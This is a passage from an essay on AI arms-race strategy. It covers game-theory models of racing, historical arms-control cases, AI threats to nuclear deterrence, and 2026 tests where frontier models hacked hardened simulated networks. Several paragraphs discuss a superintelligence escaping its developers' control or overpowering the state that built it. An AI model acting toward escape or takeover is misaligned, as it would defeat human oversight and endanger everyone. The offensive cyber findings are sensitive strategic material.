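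Another idea is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its software would have to determine whether an attack was under way, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that switches itself off when it enters a certain country's airspace is a much simpler case, since its software only has to determine its location. Even so, the rival would need to know that most American weapons had such limits and that nobody could remove them.

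A runner-up may not need complete proof that the leader is bound. If it expects to catch up in five years, a promise that holds for five years is enough. Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures together could make the runner-up confident enough not to start a war, though it might still feel far from safe.

### Paying the runner-up to stay second

A leader can also offer the runner-up something for staying behind. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a GovAI working paper that does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The runner-up agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up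 nuclear weapons, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

Because nobody enforces the bargain, it holds only while both sides prefer it to racing. The paper finds that when the rewards for being first are high, this can require a gap between the two sides that is neither too small nor too large.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 and that the runner-up loses 2 by racing. The leader can offer to share its discoveries if the runner-up agrees not to race. They are worth 25 to the runner-up, which would not have to make them again, but the leader loses 10 in advantage by sharing them. If the runner-up is close behind, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 38 to it, so it refuses the offer. If its chance is 20 per cent, racing is worth only 18, so it accepts. The leader also benefits, because it gives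 up 10 to remove a 20 per cent risk of losing 100. But if the runner-up's chance is only 5 per cent, the leader would be giving up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so it keeps its discoveries. The runner-up then races anyway, because a 5 per cent chance of 100 is still worth more than the 2 it loses by racing.

High stakes keep the distant runner-up in the race. If being first were worth only 20, a 5 per cent chance of it would be worth 1, which is less than the cost of racing, so the runner-up would give up without any payment.

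The leader might prefer to pay the runner-up in money. This can fail because the runner-up stops learning while the leader moves ahead, so the runner-up's threat to start racing again weakens every year. Once its chance of winning has dropped from 20 to 5 per cent, the leader has little reason to go on paying. The runner-up can foresee this and may refuse the first payment. Sharing technology avoids this commitment problem because it keeps the runner-up close enough to race again if the leader cheats.

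Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs perfect knowledge of what the other is doing. The amount of secrecy a bargain can tolerate depends on how much a cheat gains before the other side notices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) calculates this gain for AI companies that have agreed to slow down. If they move at a fraction g of full speed, and it takes time L to discover that one has returned to full speed, the cheat gains a lead of L × (1 − g). At half speed with a six-month delay, the lead is three months of progress, which the honest company does not recover simply by speeding up too. Letting rivals see models before their release shortens the delay and makes cheating less attractive.

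American chip controls work against this kind of bargain. Anthropic hopes they will lengthen the American lead, which might make Americans feel safer but would also give them less reason to offer China anything. Chinese copying of American models also works against it, because China has little reason to promise restraint in return for discoveries it can already copy.

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests going much further and giving the rival the leading model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader willing to do this could end the race at any time. But it would also lose its lead, and with it any power to insist on conditions. China would still have fewer chips to run the model on. Stafford and Trager's bargain keeps the leader in front, so it is easier to imagine a government signing it.

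### Japan accepts three-fifths

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of the clearest cases of a great power agreeing to be weaker than its rivals. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. By 1921 Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget. At a conference in Washington that winter, the three countries agreed with France and Italy to limit their battleships and battlecruisers and to build almost no new ones for ten years. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3.

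Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. They believed a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, slightly too small to attack with confidence, but if Japan had 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times as large. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams during the talks and learned that Japan would settle for 60 per cent if it had to, so the American negotiators didn't give way.

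In return Japan got a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. It covered Guam and the Philippines, which the United States held, as well as British Hong Kong and several Japanese islands, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would have to sail nearly 4,000 miles from Hawaii, with no strong base at the other end for fuel and repairs. The ban made the American navy much less dangerous in Japanese waters without shrinking it, which may have been worth more to Japan than the missing 10 per cent.

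Japan could also check whether the United States was keeping to the ban on bases. A naval base takes years to build, and Japanese agents or passing ships could see one going up on Guam long before it was ready. Battleships were also slow to build and hard to hide, so the treaty could work without inspectors. If the United States had cheated, Japan would have had time to start building again. A rival would get no such warning if an AI leader broke a promise not to use a model in a certain way, because the leader could do so within hours. Keeping the leader's chips in another country comes closer to the ban on bases, since the leader would need months or years to replace them.

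Japan would also have been worse off without the treaty. Congress had approved a huge warship-building programme in 1916, and Japan could not have matched it for long. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, argued that Japan could not pay for a war with the United States and that only the United States could lend it the money. The Americans doubted that Congress would keep paying for the ships. As in Stafford and Trager's model, each side was giving up a race it could have resumed, and neither was threatening to attack the other's ships while they were being built.

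Navies kept competing after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the size of each cruiser, a warship smaller than a battleship, but not the number, so they built more cruisers. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed much of that gap. A limit on the largest AI training runs might similarly lead developers to put their effort into getting more out of smaller ones.

The leader, the United States, kept to the terms. For most of the period it did not build all the ships it was allowed, so Japan was stronger relative to it than the ratio implied. Opposition within Japan ended the arrangement. Many Japanese naval officers had always thought the ratio humiliating, and in 1930 they accused the civilian government of overruling the navy to sign the London treaty. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. The navy then forced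 out many of the officers who had supported the limits.

Japan's aims were changing as well. In 1931 its army seized Manchuria without waiting for the government's approval. A navy with three-fifths of the American tonnage might be able to defend Japan, but it was less suited to keeping the United States out while Japan built an empire in China. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits ended at the close of 1936. Patell and Guest worry about a change of government in the leading state, but in this case the runner-up's government changed, and no assurance from Washington about Japan's safety would have satisfied officers who wanted parity.

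The leader, the United States, was hurt by its promise not to add fortifications in Guam and the Philippines. Japan took Guam within days of entering the war in December 1941 and the Philippines within about five months. The treaty was only partly responsible, because Congress could have paid to fortify Guam after the treaty expired at the end of 1936 but refused.

Leaving the treaty did not make Japan safer either. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, then about 70 per cent as strong as the American one, would fall to 50 per cent by 1943 and 30 per cent by 1944. With their fuel also running down under an American oil embargo, they decided that if war was coming, they should start it in 1941.

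## The view that racing is more dangerous than coming second

Some writers think that racing to superintelligence would be worse than coming second, even for the likely winner, though they don't claim that second place is safe. They think such a race would be a mistake similar to Japan's decision to go to war in 1941. Japan's leaders chose war partly because they expected to be weaker later, and it harmed the country far more than second place at sea would have.

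### Three barriers to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two beliefs behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this. The title alludes to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended that project as a model for developing AGI.

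If both beliefs are true, a state that races may provoke a war with its rivals. If it avoids or survives such a war, it may lose control of the AI, and if it keeps control, the AI may give a few people enough power to destroy its political system. The state wins only if it gets past all three dangers. With an 80 per cent chance of getting past each, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of winning, even if no rival overtook it.

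The first barrier is that a rival may attack out of fear. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with hackers or conventional missiles, in the hope that the war stays limited. Rivals that didn't grasp what superintelligence meant would have no such reason, but they would not be racing either, so the leader would have nobody to beat. The leader could try to hide the project, but huge data centres and their electricity use are hard to conceal. Rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, but in a race that close the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

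Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals can keep up if their spies can steal the leader's models and have more reason to attack if they can't. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the runners-up regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, since the players don't suffer the consequences of a real war. A real government might prefer even a steep decline to a nuclear war, so the risk of attack is high only if the rival believes that a limited attack would stay limited.

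The argument about loss of control doesn't depend on what the rival believes. To be decisive, the leader's AI would have to defeat existing armed forces and also any AI a few months behind it. Its abilities would therefore have to improve very fast, leaving developers little time to notice and correct a fault. A system able to overpower every foreign army could also overpower the army of the state that built it.

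In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants. Advanced models may help technical research in these ways, but laws and treaties take time to negotiate however good the models are.

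The danger would also continue after somebody won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and making the AI obedient deals directly with only one of them. For instance, a ruler could still misuse an obedient system, or people could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer governed themselves. If the five risks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent.

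The threat that a race poses to democracy at home matters most to people who want to race in order to protect democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race also favours speed and secrecy, which leave voters and legislators little chance to set limits. The danger is greatest with a single secret government project. In 2026 the United States has several companies competing at the frontier, and each partly checks the others, unless recursive self-improvement allows one to pull away.

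All three barriers depend on superintelligence being decisive, and nobody knows whether it would be. This uncertainty makes both the dangers of racing and the worst consequences of losing less likely, so it doesn't by itself favour racing. It strengthens the case for ordinary competition in chips and useful applications, which Katzke and Futerman don't oppose.

### What the winner does next

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Its success would show everyone that AGI was possible and give China a reason to hurry. The United States could try to wreck Chinese AI programmes by hacking or bombing them, share its AI to appease China, or simply enjoy faster economic growth until China had AGI too. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easy stopgap, and says that people who want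 to race should explain which of these policies they expect and why.

The United States started the Manhattan Project for fear that Germany would get an atomic bomb first, and continued it after it became clear that Germany had no serious rival project. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the American one. The mathematician John von Neumann had favoured attacking the Soviet Union first, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but Gwern notes that such an attack was never going to happen.

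A winner that lets its rival catch up has gained only a few years. If China later built AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, the United States would be in danger however good its own AI was. To prevent this, the United States would have to stop China from reaching that level and keep checking that China had stopped. Inspections good enough for this could also support an agreement not to race in the first place. But an agreement needs the rival's consent, while a winner might be strong enough to impose inspections without it.

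Aschenbrenner's plan to make superintelligence safe first and then offer China a deal relies on that strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack before the United States was ready, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

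### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Even if racing is this dangerous, a government might race because it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman think this is more like a trust dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to race if its rival races but to hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists also call a trust dilemma a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

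In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let h be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10h on average and racing is worth 2h + (1 − h), or 1 + h, so holding back is better if h is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. Inspections could miss a lot and still give each side that much confidence. But these payoffs are invented, and if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

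Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how one game can turn into the other. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them as the argument proceeds. They give only the payoffs, and warn that the order matters more than the exact numbers. The last column of the table, added here, shows how confident each side would need to be if the numbers were taken literally.

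| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Chance that the rival holds back, above which holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | None is high enough |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | None is high enough |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | None, though at 100% the choices are equal |
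| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The dangers of a race don't change either side's choice in the second row, because they reduce only the payoff when both sides race. They would matter more if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reduced the payoff from racing alone. That would be reasonable, since a state with no competitors can still lose control of its AI.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates how large the risk of catastrophe must be to remove the incentive to race alone. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, so racing alone is tempting only if the chance of success times the value of winning is greater than the chance of catastrophe times the harm it would do. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, racing alone stops being tempting once the risk passes 10 per cent. If it would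 be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be in both countries' interest.

How bad losing would be doesn't affect this threshold, because a side that races alone has nobody to lose to. But it does affect how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. If second place is worth −1, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than about 44 per cent likely to do so. If second place is worth −5, that likelihood has to be more than about 71 per cent. Two governments that would both rather not race could therefore race out of fear of coming second.

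*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a more general condition. In its model, AGI is worth A to the country that develops it first and B to the other. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

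Suppose that first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of coming first. The left side is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the race is still a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10. If second place were worth 80, the left side would be 6, and the same cost would be enough to end the dilemma. A country can therefore make cooperation possible by making second place worth more to its rival, even if AI becomes no safer.

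Repeated choices can also help, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI seems far away. With second place worth 40 again, suppose that each year before AGI arrives is worth 3 to each country if both are careful, 1 if both race, and 5 to a country that races alone. The threat then keeps both careful until the chance of AGI arriving in any given year passes about 55 per cent. After that, a country that cheats has too little time left to suffer the punishment, so cooperation could break down when the danger is greatest.

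Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, is more pessimistic. It models a contest in which cooperation would give the United States and China the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in this model, as does adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of striking first. The two RAND studies differ on the effect of repetition, but both find that cooperation becomes possible if the shared risks are large enough.

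Even then, inspections may be hard to arrange, because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think work on superintelligence would be fairly easy to separate from civilian AI, so inspectors would not have to see much else. Easy separation looks less likely in 2026, when the companies automating AI research also sell models to the public.

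### How good second place has to be

The models mostly concern whether two sides could hold back together. A government that doubts its rival will cooperate has to decide whether to hold back alone. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what that decision depends on. In this calculation, winning is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and second place v. If v is 0.7, the government is indifferent between second place and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe.

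Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a government, coming second is worth v, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that racing carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and that, if there is none, the government wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise comes second. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4v), or 0.42 + 0.28v. If the government holds back, it comes second unless there is a catastrophe. If holding back cuts the risk to 10 per cent, it is worth 0.9v, which is better than racing when v is above about 0.68. If holding back cuts the risk only to 25 per cent, it is worth 0.75v, which is better than racing only when v is above about 0.89.

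If restraint doesn't reduce the risk at all, holding back alone makes sense only if second place is better than winning (v above 1). Even if restraint removed the risk completely, v would have to be above about 0.58. The case for holding back alone therefore depends on second place being fairly good and on one side's restraint making everyone safer.

People disagree widely about v, the value of coming second. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. For him, v was close to 1. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and his co-authors expect to be echoed in an AI race, puts v below 0, so no reduction in risk could persuade someone who believed it to accept second place.

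Katzke and Futerman describe a government that races although it knows the danger. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead. If Americans think Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, they will go ahead, because 10 is less than 20. But if China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own, and the only aim is to avoid harm, stopping is better as long as Americans think Chinese domination would be less than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction.

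### If the rival races anyway

The main objection to holding back alone is that it gives no protection from a rival's mistakes. If the United States stopped and a Chinese superintelligence escaped control, Americans could die along with everyone else. Restraint might also raise the risk if it handed the lead to somebody more reckless. If it raised the risk from 30 to 35 per cent in the example above, holding back would be the worse choice even if second place were as good as winning. Rendall and colleagues recognise that the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

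Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that races convinces others that they must race too, so racing out of fear that China will race could lead China to do so. If American restraint has an even chance of persuading China to slow down, and a Chinese slowdown would cut the risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the average risk under restraint is 20 per cent. Restraint is then better if v is above about 0.81. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they note that extinction may be much worse than losing to it.

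In the RAND model, by contrast, a country never gains by holding back if its rival accelerates. The model assumes that the whole cost c falls on both countries as soon as one accelerates, so the second loses nothing more by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. With first place worth 100 and second place 40, a country should hold back even when its rival accelerates if its own acceleration would add more than 18 to the shared cost. A second racer could add a lot of danger by forcing the first to skip tests, even if two uncontrolled superintelligences would be hardly worse than one.

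It is hard to tell how much China's pace depends on American racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat because doing so benefits them. If they are right, American restraint would leave fewer reckless competitors than its critics fear. Restraint would also slow China directly to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American models. But Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it might treat an American pause as an opportunity. It would also have to believe the pause was real before it slowed down in response.

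### Giving up germ weapons in 1969

The United States once gave up an entire class of weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes how both countries had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. He extended the decision to toxins the following February, and the country destroyed its stockpile over the next few years but kept researching defences, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

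Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the two countries removed the British draft's provisions for on-site inspection and its ban on research. The Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, as it began a huge secret expansion of its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls this by far the largest such programme any country has had.

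Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which rivals recognised a shared danger and chose restraint. That description fits the United States much better than the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders continued their biological weapons programme despite American restraint, and without inspectors nobody could prove it. A paper from the National Defense University in Washington explains that most of what outsiders know about the programme came from people who had worked in its civilian branch, Biopreparat, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not told about the most important decisions.

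The Soviet leaders may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. The biological weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that American intelligence had spread false stories about a continuing secret programme. These stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand its production of anthrax weapons, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a rival will follow an example of restraint, because American intelligence was hiding the fact that the programme had ended. An AI developer that announced a pause but kept its best models secret could likewise make rivals suspect that it had not stopped.

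Yet falling behind did the United States little visible harm. The Soviet Union never attacked it with germs or used its lead to extract concessions. American restraint also removed one source of accidents, but the Soviet programme remained another. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely spreads between people, but the Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which could have spread abroad.

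In the earlier calculation, v would be close to 1, because winning a germ weapons race was worth little more than losing it. Biological weapons are unpredictable and slow to act, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Stopping did not require it to give up an important industry, and the Soviet Union could not use one germ weapon to design the next one faster. Frontier AI has enormous civilian value and is already speeding up its own development, so a country that stopped would lose much more. It could rely on its nuclear weapons, as the United States did, only if its rival's AI could not find or disable them.

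## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear rival

Strategists use the term "splendid first strike" for a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. No state has tried one. The attacker would have to disable silos, missile trucks, bombers and submarines almost simultaneously, then intercept any surviving missiles that were launched in response. If better AI made this possible, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI would lose its main protection.

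Published studies discuss four ways in which AI might help disarm a nuclear rival: finding submarines, tracking mobile launchers, shooting down missiles, and disabling the systems that carry warnings and orders. An attacker would probably have to combine them. Silos are simpler to target because they can't move, but the attacker has to hit them before their missiles launch.

### The case that AI makes it affordable

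Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high cost of missile defense has protected nuclear arsenals more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI did most of the leader's engineering and cut the cost of interception to $100,000, while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the leader would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s, even without superintelligence or better robots.

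The figures Pimpale cites support a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of these costs, the companies would save about half to two-thirds of their spending. A tenfold saving would also require AI to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some of this, because production costs include engineers' time and parts that are expensive mainly to design and test. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork.

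In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need another two to five years to build the systems needed to disarm a nuclear rival. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt it, and puts the present American lead at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, the runner-up would have equally good AI long before the leader finished building. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a much longer lead, which he thinks could develop once AI does more of its own research.

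### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find on submarines, and missing even one submarine could be disastrous for an attacker. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from many instruments. Besides underwater microphones, navies have detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface. None of these clues is reliable alone, but a program comparing thousands of them might find a pattern that analysts would miss. Pimpale would add underwater drones, which could follow a submarine after a satellite had detected it.

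To monitor the oceans continuously, the attacker would need a large fleet of satellites and a huge number of drones or fixed sensors, some of them in waters the rival patrols. Today's drones have little endurance and struggle to communicate secretly. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, so such a network would probably not be ready before the 2030s. US rivals would see much of it being built.

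A state with weaker AI could respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jamming the attacker's signals, or keeping its submarines near home, where its navy can chase away hunters. Russian and Chinese submarines already tend to stay closer to home than American ones. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, passes on a colleague's suggestion that states could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

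Submarines have lost some of their protection before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States a splendid first strike, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. A state that discovered a weakness in its submarines today could change their routes quickly but not their design. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031 (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*).

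### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search all of them. AI is well suited to finding a known type of vehicle in a large set of images, and China has shown what its launchers look like by parading them through Beijing. Even an approximate location for each truck would help an attacker, because bombing a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

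Better tracking might arrive sooner than a network for finding submarines, because much of the data already exists. The leader could install a better program without building anything a foreign government could see. Winter-Levy worries that a runner-up could therefore be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. But continuous tracking would require many more satellites, which the runner-up would notice.

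Most of the countermeasures are cheap. In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani suggested covering roads with netting and building dummy launchers. Crews have also moved launchers at night or under cloud. This works less well against radar satellites, which can image the ground in both conditions, but tunnels would still help. In a crisis, the runner-up could attack the satellites themselves, but the leader might take that as the start of a war.

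Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their truck-mounted launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and hiding places don't protect a truck while it is parked there. In a surprise attack, most of the launchers would be at known locations. The runner-up can avoid this by keeping more trucks on the road, but that costs more and leads to more accidents with nuclear weapons.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

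A good enough missile defence would let the leader attack without destroying all of its rival's weapons on the ground. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If it fired two at each of 22 incoming missiles, it would use them all and could expect to stop 17 or 18. AI might help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, or help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. Pimpale envisages thousands of them on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

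At any moment, most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the world. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to be sure of destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch. By that estimate, Pimpale's 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and far fewer of the faster-burning missiles that a great power might have. Even at $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million, while the missile in Pimpale's example costs $1 million. A tenfold saving would therefore not be enough to defeat a large salvo, though it might be enough to stop a few missiles that survived a first strike, which is the use Pimpale has in mind.

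The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence, will take three years to build, which the forum post calls optimistic. Winter-Levy writes that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Building satellites and launch sites on that scale would give rivals years of warning.

A runner-up could use those years to build more missiles, or decoys that cost much less than interceptors. It could also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo, and Fearon thinks American missile defence is part of the reason. He adds that a desperate state might smuggle weapons into the leader's territory in advance. Smuggling would make an accident or a theft more likely, but a perfect missile defence would not prevent it.

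### Disabling command and communications

A nuclear weapon doesn't protect a state whose leaders cannot learn of an attack or order a response. A cyberattack might blind the satellites and radars that warn of incoming missiles, or stop an order from reaching the forces. The attacker would need no new factories, so its ability to carry out such attacks could improve as fast as its AI. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim recovered. Winter-Levy agrees that the attack would mainly delay a response, though even a short delay could help an attacker that was also hunting missile-carrying submarines and trucks.

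The usual defence is an air gap, with no connection between the system and outside networks. Fearon recommends stricter air gaps, along with random codes printed on paper. States can also build several backup systems that use different software, and bury command posts up to 700 metres underground. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the weapons themselves are primitive by today's standards. The first ones contained no computer, and a missile can fly with technology that engineers of the 1950s would have recognised.

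Killing a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the commander would open if they concluded that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, and Russia has reportedly kept it.

### What the 2026 hacking tests say about military networks

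The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted any way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168. Both models did original research, testing ideas and building their own tools.

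GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours. Pimpale did not expect AI to complete multi-day tasks independently until the early 2030s, so that part of his forecast may have been too slow. The satellites and interceptors in his forecast would still take years to build.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual protections. Automatic software guarded the machines, but no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

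Zero Energy ran entirely on the organisation's own premises, with no cloud services, which is unusual for a company and makes it similar in that respect to an isolated military network. But the main protection of an isolated network is that outsiders can't reach it, and the models never had to overcome that barrier. They also attacked Windows, which is among the most widely studied software in the world, while nuclear command systems use several kinds of software and sometimes none. The models could fail and try again for hours, whereas a failed attempt on a nuclear network might alert the people guarding it and start a war without the surprise the attacker was relying on. Taking over one administrator's account is also a much smaller task than blocking every path a launch order could take.

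Another test, by the American contractor Booz Allen, used equipment less like an office's: industrial controllers, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in separate zones like those of a real factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that frontier models achieved all eight objectives, and in one run took just over 16 minutes to get from the perimeter to the control systems. The barriers between zones slowed them down, but they often found another route. They relied largely on default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols. Unusual equipment may therefore give little protection once an attacker is inside. The test doesn't show whether the models could break into an isolated network, because although the laboratory was cut off from the outside world to prevent harm elsewhere, the models started with a connection to it.

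A perfect test record also gives an attacker less confidence than it might seem. A model that fails one time in ten still has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding 23 times in a row. AISI could run its test repeatedly on the network it wanted to measure, but an attacker would have to practise on a copy of its rival's network, built from what its spies had learned.

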